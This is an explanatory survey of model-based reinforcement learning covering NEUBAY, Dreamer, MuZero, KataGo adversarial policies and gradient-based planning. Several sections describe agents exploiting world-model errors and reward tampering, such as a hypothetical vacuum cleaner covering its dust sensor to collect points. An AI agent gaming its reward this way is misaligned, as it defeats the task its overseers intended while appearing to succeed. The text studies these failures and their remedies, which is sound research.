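Most of the resulting rollouts are far longer than MBPO's. In 21 of the 23 tasks with a 1,000-step limit, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

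Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. These included D4RL's walking robots and NeoRL, which has the same robots but less varied recordings. They also included a robotic hand called Adroit and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The table compares NEUBAY with whichever pessimistic method that uses a model did best on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
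|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

Pessimistic methods lead on every benchmark, though only narrowly on D4RL. NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them.

Rollout length mattered most. When Ni and colleagues ended rollouts once disagreement reached the 90th percentile of its values in the recordings, instead of the maximum, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Values were again severely overestimated, as expected from Sims and colleagues' explanation.

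The evidence for memory is more mixed. An agent without memory, which saw only the current state, averaged 75.8 on D4RL and 66.8 on NeoRL, where it did slightly better than NEUBAY. So the ability to adapt during deployment, the main benefit in the slot-machine example, made little difference for the walking robots. But in the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, memory raised the average from 1.3 to 43.2.

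### Where pessimism still wins

Which approach works better seems to depend on how varied the recordings are. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour and on 5 of 7 with mediocre but fairly varied behaviour. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 where the behaviour was mediocre and narrow. Averaging over models helps only if at least one of them is close to the truth, and Ni and colleagues suggest that their 100 models may not represent the real possibilities well enough on these narrow datasets.

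Another experiment added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On D4RL, small penalties made almost no difference to the average score, while the largest cut it to 57.4. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cut the four-task average from 43.2 to 5.0. But a penalty raised the score on Hopper from 54.2 to 105.8 with medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 with random data, so removing it altogether would be a poor general rule too. The datasets that benefited needed different values of the penalty coefficient λ.

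Ni and colleagues chose settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the true environment, as did the researchers they compare themselves with. Both groups' published scores therefore show how well a method performs when some real trials are available for tuning, and a hospital with only its records might get worse results. Ni and colleagues suggest that future versions could test settings in the learned models instead. That would need care, because in the Doom experiment the temperature with the highest simulated score did worst in the actual game.

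Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for poor or moderately varied data, and only where the agent can adapt during deployment. They say designers can put the penalty back for safety-critical uses. The agent lost at most 3 points out of 40 by trying plan B once, but one trial of a wrong chemotherapy dose could do permanent harm.

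## Dreamer agents and learned reward predictors

The models in MBPO and MOPO predict physical measurements such as a robot's joint angles. Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and co-workers have developed since 2019, can learn from images alone. Like the Doom agent, it trains its policy on imagined latent states, but it keeps collecting real experience as it learns. It also has to learn to predict which states earn reward, and the policy can exploit errors in those predictions too.

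*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari games. To the researchers' knowledge, it was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a staged curriculum. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, because it requires first finding raw materials and crafting a series of tools. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps.

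### Training in imagination

DreamerV3's world model carries a memory, h, from one step to the next. It processes each step of a recording as follows.

1. It updates h using the previous memory, latent state and action.
2. An encoder combines h with the new image to produce the latent state z.
3. A *dynamics predictor* guesses z from h alone, without the image.
4. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and rebuild the image.

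Training fits the predicted rewards, episode ends and images to the recorded ones. It also reduces the difference between the probability distributions produced by the dynamics predictor and the encoder, measured by *KL divergence*. Once this divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), DreamerV3 stops reducing it and trains only the other predictions.

The policy network, or *actor*, and the value network, or *critic*, then practise on imagined rollouts. As in MBPO, each rollout starts from a stored real state. It lasts 16 steps. The actor chooses the actions, and the dynamics predictor supplies the latent states in place of the encoder. The estimated return at each step is

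Rₜ = rₜ + γ·cₜ·[(1 − λ)·vₜ₊₁ + λ·Rₜ₊₁],

where r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and v is the critic's estimate of the return from a state. The number λ, which has nothing to do with MOPO's penalty, sets how far the estimate relies on later imagined steps instead of the critic. At the end of the rollout, R is simply the critic's estimate. The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor makes an action more likely if the return after it beats the critic's prediction.

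The actor also plays in the real environment, without looking ahead, and the new experience goes into the store, where all the networks keep training on it. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) keeps this procedure but changes how the world model learns its latent states. It specifies that the critic learns from both imagined and replayed experience, while the actor learns only from imagined rollouts. A real reward can therefore influence the actor only by first changing one of the other networks.

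### Four predictions that can be too high

An actor trained this way can benefit from errors in the dynamics, the reward, the episode end or the value. Dynamics and reward errors combine because the reward predictor scores the states imagined by the dynamics predictor. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates their effects for models that represent the world as a graph, and the reasoning also fits Dreamer. If the imagined state is off by d, the reward error is at most L·d + ε, where L is how sharply the predicted reward can change with the state and ε is the reward predictor's own error. If d grows by δ at every step, the reward errors over 16 steps can add up to 136·L·δ + 16·ε. The L·δ term grows with the square of the rollout length, while the ε term grows linearly.

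*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward noise with an average of zero doesn't bias the policy's updates, and that its effect shrinks with more rollouts. But more rollouts don't remove a trained predictor's consistent mistakes.

Reward predictors are likely to make such mistakes on rare events, and a predictor that misses a penalty overrates the behaviour that caused it. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a Dreamer-style system for simulated driving, replayed the actions from 512 recorded trajectories in its world model. The reward error grew with rollout depth. The model reproduced the common near-zero rewards well, but its predictions diverged from the recordings on the rare negative rewards.

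An error in predicting when episodes end can raise the actor's predicted return just as much. Suppose a risky driving style earns 1 point per step and ends the episode on 5% of steps, but the model predicts 1%. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, this driving style is worth about 19 points, but its value under the model is about 77.

The critic has the most influence because the effective horizon is 333 steps, so the 16 imagined rewards carry less than 5% of the total weight and the critic has to estimate the rest. Sims and colleagues found runaway values in a similar setting, with short rollouts that start from stored states. However, a DreamerV3 actor that heads for an overrated state will go there in the real environment and record what it finds. The critic also trains directly on replayed rewards, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues added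 this for environments where rewards are hard to predict. They also found that randomly initialized reward and value networks could predict large rewards and delay learning, so they initialized both to predict zero.

### A sensor that the agent can cover

Everitt and colleagues' current-reward-function agent scores imagined states with a reward function it already holds. Dreamer is similar in that its current reward predictor scores every imagined step, so the actor gains nothing in imagination from changes that later training might make to the predictor. But the predictor learns to predict the reward signal the agent receives, and tampering can change that signal.

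A hypothetical vacuum cleaner has a sensor that faces the floor behind it, and it gets one point for every second the sensor detects no dust. Under the sofa, a hanging flap of fabric covers the sensor, which then detects no dust even though the floor is filthy. The cleaner once got stuck there, so its stored experience includes the high reward that followed. It now compares two 10-second plans.

| Plan | Points received | Points Dreamer predicts | Points for predicted clean floor |
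|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Park under the sofa | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Dreamer learns to park under the sofa. Its prediction is correct and its return gap is zero, so this is reward tampering rather than model exploitation. The last column is for an agent with a different design, which cleans the kitchen. It scores the floor that its world model predicts by a fixed rule of one point per second of clean floor.

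The rule has to be based on the floor's condition, because a fixed rule that counted predicted "no dust" readings would also award 10 points for parking, the same problem as the fake diamonds in Everitt and colleagues' grid. As with any belief-based reward, that condition has to be inferred from the latent state. DreamerV3 may be a reasonable starting point, because its latent states have to contain enough detail to rebuild the image. Hafner and colleagues found that the agent's performance depended mainly on this reconstruction training rather than on learning to predict rewards and values. Even so, the fixed rule would fail if the world model wrongly predicted a clean floor under the sofa.

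*Dream to Remember* (2026), a method for teaching robots one task after another, comes closer to the second design. A separately trained classifier predicts whether an imagined latent state satisfies the task, and each step that passes earns 1 point. The rollout stops once the classifier is more than 90% confident, so the policy can't keep collecting points after finishing. The classifier can still misclassify an unfamiliar state. The researchers didn't train a reward model for another world model, A2World, because they considered A2World too inaccurate to optimize a policy in.

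### How large the gaps are

*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports that DreamerV3 imagined rewards 50 times as high as the real ones in AntMaze. After 500,000 steps, the imagined reward averaged 1.50 across five training runs, while the reward in the stored experience averaged 0.030. The agent was failing at the task, with a return below 0.05 in evaluation. When the maze gave frequent rewards instead of rare ones, the difference between imagined and stored reward stayed below 0.05.

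This evidence is weak because it comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher and doesn't compare the same policy in the model and in the environment. The imagined rollouts follow the latest policy, while the stored experience comes from every policy so far. The ratio was already 50 after 100,000 steps, when the two averages were 0.10 and 0.002. The absolute difference did grow, but a ratio to a number this close to zero is a poor measure of how serious the error is.

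Khassanov also claims that a fall in the KL divergence predicts the gap about 50,000 steps in advance, with a correlation of −0.91. But the divergence fell steadily throughout training while the gap rose steadily, and any two such trends correlate strongly. One proposed remedy is to put more weight on the divergence when it drops below 0.5 nats. DreamerV3 ignores the divergence below 1 nat, so the extra weight would do nothing unless that cutoff were removed. Khassanov predicts a 14-fold reduction from combining three remedies but has yet to confirm it by experiment.

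In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) made a much better comparison of predicted and actual rewards. They trained Dreamer-style agents on four robot tasks from DeepMind Control, with five runs per task. They let the trained policy act inside the world model for 50 steps from each of 1,000 starting states per run, then executed the same actions in the simulator. The world model systematically overestimated the rewards. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a real observation before each one, so the overestimates came from feeding the model its own output.

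Berger and colleagues' explanation is that imagined rollouts drift towards familiar latent states, regardless of what the real robot would do. For example, a model might predict that a stumbling robot will recover its stride because most of its recordings show a robot running well. Once the agent is competent, familiar states also tend to be high-reward states. They base this explanation partly on two-dimensional plots of the rollouts and describe those findings as observations, not definitive results.

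The drift also makes ensemble disagreement a less reliable warning. Berger and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next latent state. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the networks' disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the normal level, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. In contrast, an ensemble that predicted physical measurements for a similar robot made wild predictions and showed high disagreement. A MOPO-style penalty might fail in a latent model because the rollout returns to states where the networks agree.

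These results still don't establish exploitation. The policy chose its actions in response to imagined states, and the simulated robot then repeated them without feedback. This probably made the gap larger than it would be for a policy that could respond to the robot's actual states. The rollouts were also three times as long as DreamerV3's, and the agents lacked some of its other features. Berger and colleagues didn't compare the trained policies with untrained ones.

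### Carrying doubt along a rollout

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a remedy for this false recovery of confidence. DreamerV3 mixes 1% pure randomness into every prediction about the next latent state. They calculate that this is equivalent to assuming 198 units of evidence for every transition, including those the agent has never experienced. Their method, LucidWM, lets the amount of evidence S vary and defines doubt as 2/(2 + S), so doubt is 1% with 198 units and 50% with only 2. Training pushes S towards zero except where recorded transitions support a higher value.

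LucidWM converts doubt about each imagined step into a trust level between 0 and 1, then multiplies λ by that level in the return estimate. A doubtful step therefore shifts weight from later imagined steps to the critic's value estimate. Because the trust levels multiply along the rollout, one doubtful step reduces the weight of everything after it, even if the imagined states look familiar again.

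In one test, LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 real falls by a simulated robot, while the usual measure, the spread of the prediction, missed them all. In a navigation task, using trust to choose actions cut the steps needed to reach the goal from 362 to 190. Neither result measures a return gap. During training, when trust in an imagined state is low, LucidWM relies more on the critic's value for that same state. Wen and colleagues' bound on the resulting error assumes that the critic is accurate. LucidWM's action selection is more conservative and assigns no value to the untrusted part of the imagined future.

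### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Dreamer 4 was trained without new experience that could correct errors in its learned models. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play and never let it practise in the real game. It then had to collect diamonds with a mouse and keyboard, a task that takes a human player about 24,000 actions.

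The agent learns in three phases. First, a transformer learns to predict the video. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. The researchers created the labels for this phase from events logged in the recordings. Finally, the policy practises in imagined rollouts while the world model stays fixed.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Despite any errors the policy exploited in the world model, imagination training made it better at the real game than Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially at getting the hardest items.

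Several features of the training limit how far the policy can stray into behaviour that the model has never seen:

- Every rollout starts from a recorded situation.
- The researchers keep a frozen copy of the imitation policy and penalize the new policy for departing from it. The penalty is 0.3 times the KL divergence between the two. Raising an action's probability from 5% to 10% produces a divergence of only about 0.02. For an action that the imitation policy would choose once in 10,000 times, raising the probability to 50% produces about 3.9.
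- The policy update uses only whether a return was better or worse than expected, and ignores by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance tasks with different reward scales. It also means that an absurdly high predicted return pulls no harder than a slightly better one.

They also trained the world model's video predictions only on sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". Half the training sequences showed players completing one of the tasks. These help with imitation, but a model that learned to predict video from them would be trained on too many successful attempts.

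The published comparison doesn't show how much each of these measures contributed. It also omits the policy's predicted return, so the gap between predicted and actual return is unknown. The world model does have errors that a policy could exploit. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes change into other items. If imagined stone occasionally turned into iron, a policy could earn the reward for iron without mining any.

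In terms of the sensor example, Dreamer 4 is closer than DreamerV3 to having a fixed reward function, because its reward predictor stops changing once imagination training begins. No new tampering can enter its data, though it would have learned to value any tampering in the original recordings. But the predictor's mistakes also go uncorrected, and Hafner and colleagues suggest that future work add a small amount of corrective experience from the real game.

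## MuZero and models trained only to predict value

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained the world model of their agent, MuZero, only to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choice of moves. Unlike DreamerV3, MuZero doesn't learn to reconstruct images from its latent states. It searches its model before acting. At Go, chess and shogi, it matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had been given the rules. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games.

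### Three networks and a search tree

MuZero's model consists of three networks:

- The *representation* network turns recent observations, such as the last few board positions, into a latent state.
- The *dynamics* network takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and the immediate reward.
- The *prediction* network takes a latent state and outputs its value, along with a *prior*, which gives each action a probability as a first guess at what the search will choose.

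The agent plans by *Monte Carlo tree search*. The tree starts as a single latent state that represents the current situation, and each pass of the search adds another latent state.

1. The program follows the tree downwards. At each latent state it takes the action with the highest score, Q + c·P·√M/(1 + N). Q is the average value the search has found for that action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the action's prior. N counts how often the search has taken that action from this state, and M counts all the actions it has taken from there. The number c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly.
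2. When the program takes an action it hasn't tried from that state, the dynamics network predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network then supplies a value and a prior for the new state.
3. The program adds this value to the rewards along the path, with discounting, and uses the total to update Q and N for the actions it took.

MuZero runs 800 search simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks a real move, favouring those the search took most often.

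During training, MuZero encodes a situation from a recorded game and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps, using the actions it took in that game. At each step, training moves the predicted reward towards the recorded one, and the prior towards the search's visit counts at that point in the game. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of the value of what follows.

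MuZero's training never compares a latent state with the board or the screen. The networks can learn any internal rules that give the right predictions, and the search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. AlphaZero's simulator prevents both. MuZero checks legality only for the move it is about to make. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy prior, which quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in the recorded games it trains on.

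### When a partial model is enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a theory of such models. Planning algorithms evaluate a policy π by repeatedly applying the *Bellman update*,

new v(s) = average of r + γ·v(s′),

where v assigns a number to each state, π picks the action, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for all of them. A planner that needs only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

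A value-equivalent model can ignore details that don't affect value, such as the wallpaper in a room. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the method as tolerating errors about observations as long as the values are correct. Grimm and colleagues found that, in small tasks, models trained this way led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity.

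A model that is good enough for some policies may not be good enough for others. Requiring it to be correct for more policies or functions can rule out more models, until only a perfect one is left. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), proves that a model with the correct values for every deterministic policy is sufficient to find an optimal policy. The guarantee fails if even one deterministic policy is left out, because that policy may be the only optimal one. The paper also connects MuZero's training to this condition, but only for the policies that collect its data.

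Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can go from the hall to the kitchen or the study, and picks up 1 gram of dirt on the way to the study. Normal suction earns 5 points in either room. Turbo suction earns 8 in the kitchen, but in the study it sucks up a loose cable and loses 10. Two policies collected the data. Both use turbo in the kitchen and normal suction in the study, and they differ only in which room they choose from the hall. The model has learned to predict that turbo earns 8 in both rooms.

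| Plan | In the data | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, turbo | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Study, normal | yes | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Study, turbo | no | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

The model is value equivalent to the real flat for both policies that generated its data, but a search over all plans picks the one that swallows the cable.

Any model trained on these recordings would lack the experience they leave out, but one trained to reconstruct the camera image would at least have to encode the cable. MuZero's training doesn't require its model to do so, because the cable never affected a reward in the data.

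### What MuZero's model gets wrong

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and Oliehoek, 2023) tests how far real MuZero models have this problem. It uses 30 agents trained on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compares the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the same actions earned in the real game.

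Over a step or two, the models predicted the returns of the agents' own policies almost perfectly. The error grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was 5 steps in Breakout and 10 in the other environments. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policies that collected their data.

To test unfamiliar behaviour, He and colleagues evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error tended to be.

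No sensible agent would choose most of those sequences, so the researchers also had models from one stage of training evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value. The effect didn't appear in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

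The last experiment tested planning. To isolate the model, the researchers replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model. They ran the search with the learned prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability, then repeated both searches with the game's true dynamics instead of the model.

- In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, a search with the uniform prior and the true dynamics kept improving as the number of passes increased, possibly even at 64. With the learned model it levelled off much sooner and at a lower score.
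- In Lunar Lander, the learned model didn't support useful planning at all, and further training didn't help, even though it reduced the error on the agent's own policy.
- In the study's first version, which used 10 Breakout agents with less training, looking further ahead improved play with the true dynamics and made it worse with the learned model.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one hurt performance more when the search used the learned model than when it used the true dynamics. In Cart Pole, extra search passes soon made up for the missing prior with the true dynamics, but not with the learned model. He et al. conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is relatively accurate.

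This is good evidence that the models are unreliable away from familiar behaviour, but weaker evidence that planners exploit their errors. The study measured the size of the errors, not their direction, and a search can fail because the model predicts too little value for good plans or too much for bad ones. The study also used small games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training, and it played as well as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. But in Atari, the benefit of searching levelled off at about 100 passes, which they attribute to a less accurate model.

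### How the prior restrains the search

Under the scoring rule, this restraint can be very strong. Suppose a state has two actions, and the search has found a value of 0.6 for the familiar one. The other is untried, so its Q is 0. If the prior gives each action 50%, the search tries the unfamiliar one on its fourth pass. If the prior gives it only 1%, the search first tries it after more than 2,000 passes, and MuZero makes only 50 in Atari. In the vacuum cleaner example, a prior that strongly favoured normal suction in the study would keep the search away from the cable.

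The same restraint would make a search of 50 passes ignore turbo even if it were the best choice in the study. During training, MuZero partly makes up for this by adding random noise to the prior at the top of the tree and by sometimes playing moves that the search took less often. If one of these moves turns out well, the networks can learn from the result. Exploring this way also means the agent occasionally makes bad moves that end with it swallowing a cable.

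The prior is also a poor measure of the model's accuracy. It is trained to match the results of earlier searches, so if a model error leads the search to overestimate a bad action, training raises that action's prior too. The agent then has to take the action and receive the real reward before training can correct the error. MuZero has a single model, so it can't use ensemble disagreement to detect the error earlier.

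Another option is to change what the model learns. He and colleagues suggest that training the model to reconstruct observations, or to keep its predicted latent states consistent with later ones, might help it generalize from limited data. COMET, from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), takes a related approach. It replaces MuZero's single latent state with a set of *slots*, each meant to represent one object, and trains the model to predict the next slots as well as rewards, values and policies. Such a model might keep track of the cable before it affected any reward. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) instead keeps MuZero's approach of learning latent states from costs and values, and studies what can be proved about it in systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. These systems are far simpler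 than Atari games, for which no comparable guarantee exists.

### Exact rules and a wrong evaluation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, identifies the source of the search model as the key difference between AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero uses a simulator that computes every position exactly, whereas MuZero learns its model, which can be biased. But AlphaZero's search also depends on a learned neural network, which estimates who is winning in the positions where the search stops.

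KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, works the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network, but had to play by the normal rules. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search iterations (called *visits*) per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

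The opponent is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its simulator handled every move correctly, but its network gave wrong estimates for positions in which the ring was doomed. More search helps if it reaches the capture, but otherwise it mostly adds positions that the same network evaluates incorrectly. Similarly, the offline agents that Sims and colleagues tested still failed when the true dynamics replaced their learned model, because the agents' value estimates were wrong.

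A trained opponent, not KataGo's own search, steered the game towards this error. The result therefore shows how badly a planner with a perfect simulator can misjudge a position, but not how often this happens in ordinary play, where KataGo remained superhuman.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The original opponent then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of them at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this defence and two others. The researchers trained new opponents against each defence, and the table shows how often those opponents won when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

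| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from known ring positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive new opponents | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

All three defended programs still lost to versions of the ring attack, though the defences made attacks harder. One opponent trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

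Since a different type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. KataGo learns mostly from games against itself, so its network can be accurate for the positions that such games produce and badly wrong about a ring that neither side would normally build. MuZero also learns board games through self-play, so its value network could have the same weakness in addition to any errors in its dynamics. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against each known attack took little computation, and they suggest that training on a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work as a defense. The main obstacle was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

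## Gradient-based planning and adversarial action sequences

CEM and MuZero's tree search use the world model only to score plans. But a world model made of neural networks is differentiable, so a program can also calculate how the score would change if each action changed slightly. A gradient-based planner uses this information to improve one plan step by step instead of comparing thousands. This is fast, but it can also lead directly to a plan that exploits the model's errors, without training an opponent to find them, as was needed to beat KataGo.

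### Differentiating a goal score

Most of the planners discussed here pursue a goal given as a picture. An encoder turns the picture into a latent state, z_goal, and the planner looks for actions whose imagined rollout ends there. With H actions, the loss is

L = ‖z_H+1 − z_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal. A low loss is good, so the loss acts as a negative return. The planner works as follows.

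1. It starts with random actions.
2. It runs the model forward through all H actions and calculates the loss.
3. It works backwards through the rollout with the chain rule to find how much the loss would change with each action.
4. It changes every action slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then returns to step 2.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Training uses the same calculation with the roles reversed, adjusting the weights while the recorded actions stay fixed.

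Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to drive 10 units forward in three steps. Its model predicts that a command of 1 moves it 1 unit, a command of 2 moves it 2 units, and so on. In reality, the wheels slip at commands above 2 and the robot moves only 0.5 units per step, but no recording contains a command that high. The planner starts with three commands of 1 and multiplies each gradient by 0.1 to get the size of the change to each command.

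| Gradient steps | Each command | Predicted position | Loss in the model | Real position | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 49.0 | 3.0 | 49.0 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 72.3 |
| Many | 3.33 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 72.3 |

Each step improves the plan in the model, but in the flat the first step made it worse than the starting plan, and the planner cannot detect this. Three commands of 2 would have taken the robot to position 6.

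In long plans, the gradient for an early action can also become very large or very small, because it is a product with one factor for every later prediction. Over 49 later predictions, factors of 1.2 multiply the gradient by about 7,600, while factors of 0.8 shrink it almost to zero.

### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The standard way to make one is to hold the classifier's weights fixed, calculate how the score for the wrong label depends on each pixel, and change the pixels to raise that score.

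Tiny changes can be enough because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only 0.01.

Gradient-based planning resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier, with actions in place of pixels and the distance to the goal in place of the label's score. A plan has fewer numbers to adjust than an image does. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, a plan of five model steps contains 50. With that many numbers, a random change still typically yields only about 14% of the improvement from a gradient step of the same length, as long as the slope stays constant. Following the gradient is therefore a much more efficient way to search for both good plans and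 model errors. Plans are also free of the requirement that an adversarial image stay close to the original picture.

As *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes, nothing in the loss keeps the actions or the imagined states close to the training data. Researchers had already tried adding such a requirement. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Rinu Boney and colleagues trained a second network on the same recordings as the world model. A denoising autoencoder receives data with added noise and learns to restore the original. If the noise has variance σ², the best possible restoration g(x) of a noisy input x satisfies

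g(x) − x = σ²·∇log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability density of noisy data. The network's correction therefore points towards more familiar trajectories. The planner can add this direction to the gradient of predicted return, so that it pays a price for strangeness. Boney and colleagues reported better planning with both gradient-based and sampling planners. The idea is close to MOPO's penalty, with unfamiliarity in place of model uncertainty.

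### A gap under gradient descent but not under CEM

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of planner on the same world model, DINO-WM. This model combines DINOv2, a frozen image encoder trained on unlabelled images, with a predictor trained on recordings of each task.

They tested for exploitation in PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze. For 50 unseen trajectories, they tracked each plan as the planner optimized it and compared two distances to the goal. The first was the loss in the model. The second came from executing the plan in the simulator and encoding the final state. The second minus the first is the *model-simulator gap*, which equals the return gap if the return is the negative loss.

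Under gradient-based planning, the loss in the model fell but the distance in the simulator did not, so the gap between them grew. Both distances fell together under CEM, with practically no gap. Since the two planners used the same model, its inaccuracy alone can't explain the difference. A gap that widens as the search continues, and only for one kind of search, is some of the most direct evidence of model exploitation in any of these systems, though the researchers report it for only one task.

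They suggest two causes. The first is that gradient descent can move a plan into latent states that the training data never contained. The second is that training teaches the model to predict the next state correctly, but doesn't ensure that its predictions change sensibly when an action changes slightly. The planning loss may therefore be rough, with many local minima, some of them in places where the model is badly wrong.

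### Retraining on corrected plans, and adversarial training

Each suspected cause has its own remedy. For unfamiliar states, Agrawal and colleagues tried *Online World Modeling*. They use the gradient-based planner to find actions that connect the start and end of a recorded trajectory, execute those actions in a simulator, and train the model on the resulting trajectory. Because this requires a simulator, they tested it on only three tasks.

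For the rough surface, they tried *Adversarial World Modeling*, which needs only the existing recordings. For each recorded latent state z, action a and next latent state z′, training minimizes

the largest value of ‖F(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where F is the predictor and no entry of the disturbances δ_z and δ_a may exceed a small limit. Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so the program approximates it. It starts from random disturbances, calculates the gradient of the prediction error, moves every entry in the direction that increases the error and cuts off anything beyond the limit. The model then learns to predict the recorded outcome despite the disturbance. This discourages it from giving very different predictions for nearly identical inputs.

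The table shows how well each combination performed, with replanning after every action. The first four rows give the percentage of successful trials. The last two tasks, in which a robot arm pushes loose particles or a rope, are scored from 0 to 100 on how closely the material matches its target shape.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, retrained on corrected plans | Gradient, adversarially trained | CEM, original model |
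|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (two rooms and a door) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Particles | 74 | not tested | 79 | 80 |
| Rope | 18 | not tested | 39 | 39 |

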